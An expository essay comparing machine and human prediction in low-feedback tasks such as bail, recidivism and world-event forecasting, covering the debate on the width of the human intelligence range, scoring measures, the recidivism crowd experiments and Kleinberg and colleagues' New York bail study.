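# Machine prediction and human experts in judgment tasks with little feedback

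## The argument and the measures it needs

Many professional decisions rest on a prediction. A judge who sets bail has to estimate whether the defendant will come back to court, a parole board whether a prisoner will offend again, and an intelligence analyst whether a government will survive the year. In low-feedback tasks like these, people learn the outcome late, seldom, or for only some of their cases. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have returned. Researchers have compared machine and human predictions in several such tasks, mostly by scoring both on records from courts and forecasting tournaments.

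The results are uneven. In bail cases, a statistical model trained on court records predicted better than the judges. At predicting recidivism (whether a person commits another crime), a commercial risk tool used in American courts only tied with a crowd of untrained people recruited online. In 2025, language models were still well behind professional forecasters at predicting world events, but a team of the best bots statistically tied with a team of ten professionals on questions that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran from May to August 2026. The following argument would explain these differences.

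1. People become skilled at a task through feedback. Where feedback is scarce, experts barely outperform novices, so the human range (the distance, on a stated measure, between an untrained person and the best human performers) is narrow.
2. A machine trained on recorded outcomes has the feedback that the experts lack, and it passes a narrow range in one step.
3. Part of every outcome is chance. This sets a ceiling, the best score that any predictor could reach with given information, and the ceiling lies close above the best people.

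It follows that in low-feedback tasks machines overtake novices and experts at nearly the same time and then stop improving. The argument would also explain the uneven results. If novices and experts both perform close to the ceiling, whether a study finds a win or a tie for the machine could depend on fairly small things, such as which novices the researchers recruited or how many cases they had.

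Each premise can fail without the others. The first moves from a claim about experts to one about "the best human performers", who may be different people. A profession could teach its members nothing while a few individuals, inside or outside it, predict far better than everyone else. Experts would then match novices, but the range would still be wide. The second premise depends as much on how far the machine improves with each version as on the width of the range. A machine that gains 0.02 on some scale per version crosses a range of 0.02 in one version and a range of 0.20 in ten. The ceiling in the third premise holds only for a given set of information, so a model that uses more than the defendant's file has a different ceiling from one that uses the file alone.

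### Two views of the human range

The argument is a more specific version of an older dispute about how fast AI in general would go from mediocre to brilliant. If the range of human ability is wide, people would have years of AI that is employable but limited, and so time to see stronger AI coming. They may not get that warning if the range is narrow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, made the best-known case that the range of human intelligence is narrow in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In his lectures he would draw intelligence as people usually see it, on a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He would then draw a second line, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left and a long stretch continuing to the right. The distance between the two humans, he wrote, is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". He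 argued that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, that any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the drawing, told him in 2006 that Einstein should be way off on the right.

That essay is about sizes and contains no timetable. The timetable came from a further step that Yudkowsky took elsewhere. Wikipedia's article on him quotes a line in which he suggested that AI might seem to leap in intelligence only because people mistake the idiot and the genius for the two ends of the scale. Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his book *Superintelligence*, as Brundage (2015) points out in the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, added illustrative dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The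 Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030, then for all anyone knows it could match an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January 2.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop, thinks the step is a mistake. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) she grants that human brains are nearly identical but denies that this shows much about machines. She compares brains to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars have something broken, such as a fuel tank, but they contain nearly all the design work for a fast car, and an afternoon of tinkering would fix them. A hobbyist whose homemade car can't yet keep up with the slowest of them has none of that design work and would need two centuries to match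 the fast ones. The hobbyist would be wrong to infer from the similarity of the cars in the yard that two miles an hour is close to several hundred. Likewise, the smartest humans may have the same design as other people, with fewer broken parts.

Grace supports this with a point from genetics. New harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, and natural selection removes them. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from such mutations, the balance between the two processes determines how much people vary, however hard it is to improve on the human design. So the spread among humans is weak evidence about how hard a machine is to improve. Her most extreme example is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living humans.

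Her separate argument that the range is wide concerns performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, which Alexander and later writers credit to Grace, collects examples. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their bodies have the same design. This evidence is weak, as the page acknowledges, because such large gaps may be uncommon and may come more from learning or non-cognitive skills than from any general ability.

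AI Impacts accepts that Grace's position has an awkward consequence. If variation among humans is poor evidence about machines, the width of the human range doesn't prove that progress is slow or fast. Grace therefore gives more weight to what machines have done. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she found that programs mostly took decades to go from beginner to champion in games such as chess, and that the clearest quick crossings came in easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. With each doubling of hardware, chess programs of the time gained 30 to 60 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players. A very rough calculation from brain sizes suggested that human brains gain about 300 points per doubling. If general AI came to scale the way brains seem to, it might cross the human range faster than the chess programs did, though Grace called this an open question.

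Alexander found the historical record convincing but thought the mutation explanation was incomplete, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looked immense. He suggested that humans might be so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is large. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project progressing at a steady pace could then take five years to reach the chimp and another fifty to pass Einstein. Alexander wasn't sure he believed this. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like the village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

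Less of this carries over to bail and forecasting than one might expect, because both sides were arguing about intelligence in general and, as AI Impacts warns, the best-documented cases were board games. Chess players learn the result of every game within hours. The argument about low-feedback tasks is consistent with Grace's whole history of chess, and adds bail, recidivism and world events to her short list of tasks where machines crossed the human range quickly. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a narrow human range was shared anatomy, which would make people alike at everything, whereas a lack of feedback would make them alike only at certain jobs.

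Matthew Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) gives the first premise some indirect support. Barnett separates learning ability, in which he thinks people differ rather little, from competence, in which they differ enormously because some have practised and others haven't. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, for example, has played for hours a day since he was five. If differences in competence come from practice, people should differ little in a job where practice teaches little. This extends Barnett's view, since he doesn't discuss such jobs, and he also allows that some people can't learn certain things however hard they try. Grace's warning still applies in full to the second premise. Even if judges and laypeople turn out to be nearly indistinguishable, only the record of machines can show whether a machine gets past them in one step.

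### Four measures on five cases

"Narrow" also needs a scale. The general dispute never had one, and AI Impacts concedes that no measure of performance is meaningful across all possible minds. Predictions are easier to score because the event either happens or doesn't, and anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome. But there are several ways to make the comparison, and they can give conflicting results.

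In a hypothetical group of five released defendants, two miss their court date. Ruth and Sam each give a probability that each defendant will miss the date. A clerk who knows the court's statistics but never opens the files says 40% for every defendant.

| | Missed court? | Ruth | Sam | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant 1 | yes | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Defendant 2 | yes | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Defendant 3 | no | 70% | 40% | 40% |
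| Defendant 4 | no | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Defendant 5 | no | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| **Accuracy** | | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| **AUC** | | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.252 | 0.142 | 0.240 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the predicted event happens, here 40%. It describes the cases rather than the forecasters, but readers need it to interpret every other number.

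Accuracy is the share of cases that a forecaster predicts correctly, once a cut-off turns each probability into a yes or a no. With the cut-off at 50%, Ruth predicts that all five defendants will miss court and is right about two. Sam is right about four and wrong about defendant 2. The clerk, who has not looked at any of the defendants, predicts that all five will turn up and is right about three.

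AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well someone ranks cases by risk. It is the chance that a random case in which the event happened was ranked riskier than a random case in which it did not, with ties counted as half. Two defendants missed court and three came, so there are six pairs to compare. Ruth ranked the defendant who missed court as riskier in all six, so her AUC is 1. Sam ranked five pairs correctly but rated defendant 3 riskier than defendant 2, which gives an AUC of 0.83. The clerk's pairs are all ties, so the clerk's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

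The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. For Sam the five squared differences are 0.04, 0.49, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01, and their average is 0.142. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, slightly better than Ruth's 0.252. Unlike accuracy, the Brier score depends on how confident a mistake was. If Sam had given defendant 2 a probability of 1% instead of 30%, his accuracy would still be 80%, but his Brier score would rise to 0.240, the same as the clerk's.

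The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If an event has true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true probability, which gives the best expected score. The second term illustrates the third premise, because it does not depend on *q* and no amount of skill can reduce it. For a fair coin, it equals 0.25.

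Sam has better accuracy and a better Brier score than Ruth, but a lower AUC. Which of them is better depends on the job. If the court could hold two people and wanted the two riskiest, Ruth's top two would be the two who went on to miss their court dates, while Sam's would include only one of them. If it wanted to know how likely each person was to return, Ruth's estimates would be far off. She greatly overestimates how common missed dates are, an error one would expect from someone who never hears how cases end. A model trained on the records gets the base rate from them, so it can beat a person on the Brier score while being no better at telling one defendant from another.

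The base rate can also make the human range look narrower than it is. Suppose only one defendant in ten misses court. The clerk, who hasn't read the files and now says 10% every time, is 90% accurate and has a Brier score of 0.09. That is only ten points less accurate than a perfect forecaster. The clerk's AUC is still 0.5, and a perfect forecaster's is still 1. A gap of only a few points in accuracy between experts and novices may therefore reflect how rare the event is more than how much either group knows.

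## What low feedback does to human prediction: the recidivism experiments

An experiment can test whether a lack of feedback keeps people from becoming skilled by giving feedback to some people and withholding it from others. No court has done this with its judges, but researchers have done it with people recruited online, who read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted which of them would reoffend. These experiments began with the well-known finding that untrained people predicted reoffending about as accurately as a risk tool that American courts use.

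### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can be low because it is delayed, missing or selective (available for only some cases, such as those of released defendants). A bail judge may face all three problems.

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses a broader pair of terms, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced in 2001. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes directly to people's judgments. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. To illustrate a wicked environment, Hogarth described an early 20th-century physician who believed he could tell by feeling patients' tongues which of them were about to develop typhoid. His predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

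The physician had plenty of feedback, all of it misleading, so an environment can be wicked without being low in feedback. Selective feedback can mislead similarly. A judge who jails every defendant without a fixed address will never see one of them return to court voluntarily, and could keep believing that none of them would. Hogarth and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. The judge learns from released defendants but has to predict the behavior of every defendant.

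A job can be kind for some predictions and wicked for others. *Is teaching a wicked game*, a post on the education blog Learning Spy, quotes Hogarth's contrast between a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether a forecast was right, and an emergency room physician. The physician sees how patients respond to treatment in the first hours but rarely learns what happens after they go home, so he could become very good at predicting their next hour while remaining poor at predicting their next month.

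Feedback alone does not make a professional's intuition trustworthy. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) set two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the professional must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein, from an opposing camp, had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. A nurse can learn to recognise an infant with an infection because there are early signs and she soon finds out whether she was right. A stock trader has no such signs to learn, because the price would already reflect any valid public information.

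Low feedback is hard to separate from low predictability, which creates a difficulty for the argument that low feedback narrows the human range. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that court judges, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers performed poorly despite their experience, whereas livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters performed well. The poor performers may have lacked feedback, or their tasks may have been close to unpredictable, or both. The two conditions are also connected, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

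If valid cues exist and people never see the outcomes, a machine trained on those outcomes could predict much better than people, but if the cues are weak, it can do only slightly better. Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to beat people in weak-cue environments mostly because an algorithm applies a weak cue the same way every time, and they expected its accuracy to remain limited. One way to separate the explanations is to give people the missing feedback. If they improve, a lack of feedback was part of the problem.

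Such a test is possible because outcomes can be recorded even when judges get little feedback about them. Broward County in Florida had data on 7,214 defendants, including whether police arrested them again within two years. A judge could have handled just as many cases without ever learning those outcomes, while a statistical model can learn from thousands of them in seconds. The records are imperfect because they contain arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, and because they don't show what people would have done during time spent in jail. But a researcher can show people the same records, one case at a time, and so give them some of the experience that a model gets.

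### A crowd ties with COMPAS

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending any better than people with no training. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the Broward County data and recruited 400 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

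Each participant read 50 short descriptions of defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and answered yes or no to whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, they learned whether they were right and what their accuracy was so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right.

On average, the participants were right 62% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS. Twenty people judged each defendant, and when Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20, accuracy rose to 67%. According to Dartmouth's 2018 announcement, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, this was statistically the same as COMPAS, although the participants had seven facts about each defendant and COMPAS had 137. A second group, who were also told the defendant's race, did about as well.

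The contrast between seven facts and 137 is less impressive than it seems. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), the risk-assessment specialists Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues note that COMPAS collects many facts about changeable circumstances but uses relatively few of them in its overall risk score. They also object to calling the result a tie, because COMPAS beat individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin and only the crowd matched it. A court would lose about three percentage points of accuracy if it replaced COMPAS with one untrained person, but none if it used a crowd of 20.

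The crowd and COMPAS were about equally accurate, but they agreed on 69.2% of the defendants, so for almost a third the prediction would depend on which of the two a court consulted. Combining the agreement rate with the two accuracy rates shows that both were right about roughly 507 of the 1,000 defendants and both wrong about 185. Of the other 308, the crowd was right about 163 and COMPAS about 145.

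Pooling the participants' predictions raised accuracy by only five points because they tended to be wrong about the same people. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority vote of 20 people who were each right 62% of the time would have been right about 86% of the time (counting ties as half). But they had all read the same few facts, and a young man with a long record looks risky to everyone, even if he does not reoffend.

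The gap between the top and bottom individual scores is poor evidence that participants differed in skill. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Kirk Bansak (2018) reports that the worst participants got 38% right and the best 80%. But each participant judged only 50 cases. If all 400 participants had had the same 62% chance of being right on every case, luck alone would have spread their scores from roughly 42% to 82%. Some participants may well have been better than others, but to identify them, one would have to test the top scorers again on new defendants.

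### The same votes as probabilities

Bansak, a political scientist, thought that Dressel and Farid had compared the crowd and the machines on the wrong measure. Courts use risk tools mainly to sort people by degree of risk, and for that they need probabilities that match how often people reoffend. For each defendant, he used the share of the 20 participants who had voted yes as the crowd's probability. He trained two statistical models on the same seven facts and tested them on defendants left out of the training. One was a logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight, and the other was a more flexible method called boosted trees.

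| | Crowd of 20 | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.0–70.3% | 65.7–71.0% |
| AUC | 0.709 | 0.694–0.751 | 0.705–0.764 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.203–0.222 | 0.196–0.217 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 repetitions, each with a new random set of test defendants. The crowd's accuracy and AUC fall inside these ranges. When Bansak instead tested the models on the same 1,000 defendants the crowd had judged and varied only the training data, the models did slightly better on both measures, which he called limited and perhaps inconclusive evidence.

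The crowd did clearly worse than the models on the Brier score. About 48% of these defendants reoffended, so giving every defendant a probability of 48% would score 0.250. The crowd scored 0.240, which is barely better, though it ranked defendants about as well as the models did. Its vote shares were too extreme, with many near 0% or 100%.

Part of this extremeness arises because Bansak had to use vote shares as probabilities. Suppose all 20 participants think that a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending. All 20 vote yes, so the vote share is 100%. If they are exactly right about the chance, the expected Brier score is 0.40, whereas a forecast of 60% would score 0.24. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities. His reanalysis gives a good reason not to use raw votes as risk scores, but it can't establish how overconfident individual participants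 were, because nobody asked them for a probability.

He also tested his own models rather than COMPAS, so his results don't vindicate COMPAS. But they do undermine Dressel and Farid's broader conclusion that their own findings cast doubt on the whole effort to predict recidivism by algorithm.

### Taking the feedback away

Holsinger and colleagues raised a different objection, that Dressel and Farid had unintentionally trained their participants. The participants learned the outcome after every answer and read only facts known to predict crime, whereas judges rarely hear how their cases turn out. The task's title, "Predicting Crime", might also have attracted people with some background in criminal justice, and the bonus might have led a few to look up the best predictors online.

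Several of the eight had spent much of their careers on risk tools, though none had ties to COMPAS. They suggested that the participants had "overfitted", or learned the quirks of particular cases, but this objection fails because every participant answered each case before learning its outcome. Their main point was a testable prediction that the participants would have been much less accurate without feedback.

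Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) ran that test in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They recruited 645 people on Mechanical Turk to judge 50 defendants each, and randomly decided who would get feedback. Participants now gave probabilities on a 30-point scale, and their pay depended on their Brier scores, so honest answers paid best. The scale left out 50%, so the researchers could convert every answer into a yes or a no.

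The researchers used four sets of cases. Two used the 1,000 Broward County defendants from the original study, once to predict any new arrest (base rate 48%) and once to predict an arrest for a violent crime (11%). The others came from different states, where officials had scored people with another risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, or LSI-R. In one of these sets, 29% were arrested again, and in the other, 9% went back to prison or jail. The researchers repeatedly told all participants the base rate.

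For the Broward County defendants, accuracy was as follows. The bottom row is the score of someone who predicts "no" for every defendant.

| | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression model trained by Lin and colleagues | 68% | 89% |
| Always "no" | 52% | 89% |

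The left column reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. Removing feedback lowered participants' scores by only two points on these data, a surprising result for Holsinger and colleagues, who had been arguing about them. On violent crime, it lowered scores by 23 points. The scores with feedback come from each participant's last ten answers, after 40 rounds of practice. In the two LSI-R sets, too, participants did worse than the tool and the regression model, and the gap was larger when they had no feedback.

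False alarms explain most of the 23 points. Of 1,000 defendants, about 110 were arrested for a violent crime. Participants without feedback were right 60% of the time, which means 400 mistakes per 1,000 defendants. At most 110 of these could be missed offenders, so at least 290 were false alarms. If participants caught half of the real offenders, they must have predicted violence for 400 defendants. They had read that the rate was 11%, but they answered as if it were three or four times as high.

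Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Feedback reduced it, although telling participants the base rate had not. Participants predicted violence less often as they saw more of those predictions turn out wrong. A person who expects about half of defendants to reoffend is already close to the actual rate of 48%, which would explain why feedback made so little difference to predictions of any new arrest.

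On violent crime, COMPAS and the regression model were no more accurate than a rule that always predicts "no". The rule scores 89% because 89% of the defendants weren't arrested for violence, and both models scored the same. It also beats participants who had practised with feedback by six percentage points and those without feedback by 29. The models' lead over people in accuracy is therefore not evidence of insight into which defendants will be arrested for violence.

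Feedback, then, mainly taught the participants how common reoffending is. It is unknown whether it also made them better at distinguishing defendants who would reoffend from those who would not. AUC would measure that, but Lin and colleagues calculated it only for participants without feedback, because those with feedback kept changing how they used the risk scale as they learned. They suspected that judges' rankings would be harder to improve than their tendency to overestimate risk. The argument about low-feedback tasks depends on feedback building skill in general, but this experiment supports only the narrower claim that people without feedback can be badly wrong about the overall rate.

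### More information helps the model

The participants' rankings had a different weakness. For the LSI-R cases, Lin and colleagues randomly varied how much participants read. Some saw only age, sex and number of past arrests, while others saw a fuller description, with a sentence on each of ten risk factors such as employment, friends and drinking.

People ranked defendants about as well as the regression model did when given the short description. The fuller description improved the model's rankings but hardly improved people's. In the set where 9% returned to prison or jail, the researchers took the half of defendants that each method ranked riskiest and counted how many of the reoffenders were in it. Picking at random would catch 50% of them. Participants with the fuller description caught 58%, the LSI-R 74% and the regression model 80%. In the set with a base rate of 29%, the figures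 were 57%, 62% and 66%.

Accuracy barely reflected this improvement. Very few of these defendants had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was "no" for nearly everyone, with or without the extra facts. The extra facts helped the model distinguish a 5% risk from a 30% risk, but both count as "no" when measuring accuracy.

The participants' rankings stayed about as good with the extra facts as before, although Sharad Goel, one of the researchers, had expected the facts to confuse people. But the comparison with the regression model isn't quite even, because the participants in it had seen no outcomes. The model had learned how much weight to give each factor from the outcomes of all the other cases in the set, nearly 2,000 in the larger one. Some of the gap may reflect people's difficulty in combining ten facts, and some may reflect the missing feedback.

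These results help explain why Dressel and Farid found a tie while later comparisons favoured the machine. Dressel and Farid used few facts, a base rate near 50% and immediate feedback, all of which favour people. They also pooled their participants' predictions, whereas Lin and colleagues calculated AUC for each person and then averaged. A crowd usually does better than its average member, so pooling might also have narrowed the gap on the fuller descriptions. The individual is the better comparison for a courtroom, because a judge normally decides bail alone.

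The tie may also be partly due to how little there was to learn from the Broward County files, where age and number of past offences provide most of the predictive power. Anyone who knows that young people with long records are riskier can predict nearly as well as the model. Kahneman and Klein's other condition also matters here. People need little feedback to use an obvious cue, and if the remaining cues are weak, a machine that finds them gains only a few points.

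### What laypeople can't show about judges

The experiments all tested untrained people rather than judges, so they don't show how much better an experienced judge would do. Testing the claim that experts barely outperform novices requires having both groups predict the same cases.

Dressel and Farid think the 2020 study underrates real decision-makers. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argued that Lin and colleagues had taken feedback "a little too literally". Judges, prosecutors and probation officers learn a great deal about people over the years, and he considers the feedback in the original experiment a modest substitute for that experience. On this view, participants who received no feedback resemble people on their first day in the job.

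That reply has some force. A judge presumably knows that most defendants don't go on to commit a violent crime, and might never make the participants' worst mistake, so the 60% can't be assumed to apply to judges. But a judge can know a lot about defendants without learning how their own predictions turned out. A judge who hears only about the defendants who are rearrested could become more pessimistic with every year of experience. Holsinger and colleagues draw the opposite comparison from Farid's, saying that 50 rounds of feedback gave the participants years of "experience" that judges never get.

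Real cases also differ from the descriptions in ways that could make judges' predictions worse. A judge hears from lawyers and victims, sees how the defendant behaves and reads files full of details that predict nothing. The participants had only relevant facts, already sorted, and earlier research had found that such structure improves human predictions. John Monahan, a psychologist who has worked with one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he didn't see how judges could match the algorithms when they face so many possible risk factors and get no feedback. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which risk tools beat judges and correctional officers. But that evidence has to come from real decisions, where nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released.

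### Forecasters who keep score

World events also complicate the definition of a low-feedback task, because the feedback depends on how a prediction is stated and scored. Suppose a television commentator and a tournament forecaster use the same news to predict whether a government will survive the year. The commentator says that it is "in serious trouble", which fits either outcome, so the commentator gets no usable feedback. The forecaster gives it a 30% chance of surviving and gets usable feedback at the end of the year, when the tournament calculates a Brier score.

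Kahneman and Klein similarly say that intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on long-term ones is usually "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Whether a task is low-feedback therefore depends on who is doing it. Forecasting is low-feedback for most people who do it, including many professionals, but much less so for those who enter tournaments.

Tournament forecasters don't have a kind environment either. A question about the end of the year doesn't resolve until then, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. A meteorologist can check a forecast every day, but a political forecaster may need hundreds of questions to find out whether the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. A serious competitor can collect that many over several years, though few judges or commentators ever will.

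This weakens the inference from scarce feedback to a narrow range of human performance. The best human forecasters may be the people who have found a way to get feedback, and bail has no comparable group because hardly anyone tracks how accurate judges' predictions are. If feedback is what matters, performance should vary less among judges than among forecasters, and machines should move from the worst human's level to the best's more quickly in bail.

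A wide range of accuracy among forecasters would not prove that feedback made the best ones good, because tournaments also select for talent. They attract people who enjoy forecasting, and their scores identify those who were good from the start, much as retesting the top participants in the recidivism experiment would have done. To distinguish selection from learning, researchers would have to assign feedback at random, as Lin and colleagues did, but for far more than 50 predictions.

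Kahneman and Klein doubted that feedback could much improve long-range political forecasts. They pointed to Philip Tetlock's research, published in 2005, in which highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events years ahead, and concluded that the task was impossible. They wrote that history would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have predicted how. But a lack of feedback might also explain why the experts did no better than the newspaper readers. We can tell the two explanations apart only if some people or machines turn out to forecast well.

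Courts could test their judges in a similar way. Lin and colleagues suggest that jurisdictions require judges to write down their estimate of each defendant's risk and later tell them how often the people they had called high-risk were arrested again. The outcomes are already in the records that the models learn from. Judges would still not learn whether the defendants they jailed would have been arrested again, but they would learn how accurate their estimates were for those who went free.

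## What it takes to show that a model predicts better than a judge

The missing outcomes that keep judges from learning also make it harder to test them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because outcomes, the "labels" from which a model learns, exist only for the cases that a human decided one way. A study that ignores the problem can score a model only on the defendants whom judges released.

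Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a way around much of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They compared a model with the judges who decided bail in New York City and concluded that the judges were misjudging which defendants were risky. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2018.

### Bail in New York City

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, set bail that the defendant must post to go free, or order detention. The judge is not supposed to consider guilt or punishment. Most states ask the judge to weigh the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit another crime. New York law at the time of the study allowed the judge to consider only the risk of a missed court date.

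New York was a good place for a comparison because the law had reduced the decision to a single prediction. Sentencing would have been a poor choice because it also depends on retribution, deterrence and remorse. A model could predict reoffending better than a judge without producing better sentences.

The researchers started with 1,460,462 cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They dropped about half because no judge had made a release decision, mostly because the police had let the person go with a date to appear in court or the case had ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 defendants. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. In its New York results, the study uses "crime" to mean missed court dates, so its headline reductions in crime are reductions in missed court dates.

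The model received about fifty facts on each defendant, covering age, the current charge and the criminal record, including any missed court dates. It had no information on race, employment or family. The judges had nearly all the facts the model had. They also saw how defendants behaved and dressed, and they had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which asked, for example, whether the defendant had a phone and whether anyone was coming to court to support them. The model was therefore compared with judges who already had a simple risk tool, although the checklist predicted only modestly well and judges seem to have given it little weight.

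The model was a set of boosted trees, the flexible method that Bansak also tried on the Broward County data. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and gives a risk for each final group. Boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. During training, the penalty for each defendant was −[*y* log *m* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *m*)], where *m* is the predicted probability of a missed court date and *y* is 1 if the defendant missed one and 0 otherwise. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. The researchers trained the model on the released defendants among 443,751 cases and tested it on 110,938 others.

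Among the released defendants in the test cases, the model's AUC was 0.707. The crowd of 20 laypeople in Florida scored almost exactly the same, but they judged different defendants and predicted a different outcome, so the two figures don't show which was better. The AUC also doesn't show whether the model beats a judge, because judges give decisions rather than probabilities and so have no AUC to compare. A model barely better than guessing would improve on judges who released defendants at random, but no model, however high its AUC, could improve on judges who already released exactly the safest half of all defendants, if it had to release the same share.

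### The riskiest 1%

The 1% of defendants whom the model ranked riskiest had an average predicted risk of 62.6%, and judges released 48.5% of them.

The defendants whom judges released from this group were not low-risk. Of those released, 56.3% went on to miss court, nearly four times the average for released defendants, and the police arrested 62.7% again before their cases ended. These rates count against the possibility that the judges had picked out defendants who looked bad on paper but were in fact reliable. The rate of missed court dates was six points lower than the model had predicted, which might mean that judges did spot some of the safer defendants, or only that the model overestimated risk at the very top of the range.

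Judges might also have known the risk and accepted it. Jailed defendants in New York City were held for about two months on average, and people can lose their jobs in that time. A judge who takes that seriously could knowingly release someone who is more likely than not to miss court. But that judge should then jail only people who are even riskier. We can't check this from one judge's cases, because we can't observe whether the jailed defendants would have missed court.

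### Lenient judges and strict judges

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, so the more lenient judges' cases supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 100 defendants, so the two groups are alike. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. The stricter judge releases 80, and 15 of them miss court.

A researcher can now rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the model's predicted risk, remove the riskiest ten as if the judge had jailed them, and count the missed court dates among the remaining 80. The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because all ten were in fact released and the court recorded whether they appeared. Suppose five of the ten missed court, including three of the riskiest five.

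| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Stricter judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then ten more jailed at random | 80 | 16 |
| Lenient judge, then the model's riskiest ten jailed | 80 | 13 |
| Lenient judge, then the model's riskiest five jailed | 85 | 15 |

The row for random jailing matters because any extra jailing prevents some missed dates. Ten people chosen at random would include two of the 18 on average. The stricter judge prevented three missed dates by jailing ten more people than the lenient judge did. The model could have prevented five by jailing ten more people, or three by jailing five more.

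In New York, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working in the courtroom that day. Cases aren't assigned by lottery, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants on average within the same borough, courthouse, month and day of the week. They used 577 such groups of cases, each with at least five judges, and sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest fifth 60.6%.

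The table gives the results of the comparison. The column for random jailing is calculated from the release rates: 6.6 is about 8% of the 82.9 defendants per 100 whom the most lenient judges released.

| | Extra jailed per 100 defendants | Cut in missed dates, random jailing | Cut, actual judges | Cut, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | about 8% | 9.9% | 20.1% |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 | about 16% | 18.7% | 32.9% |

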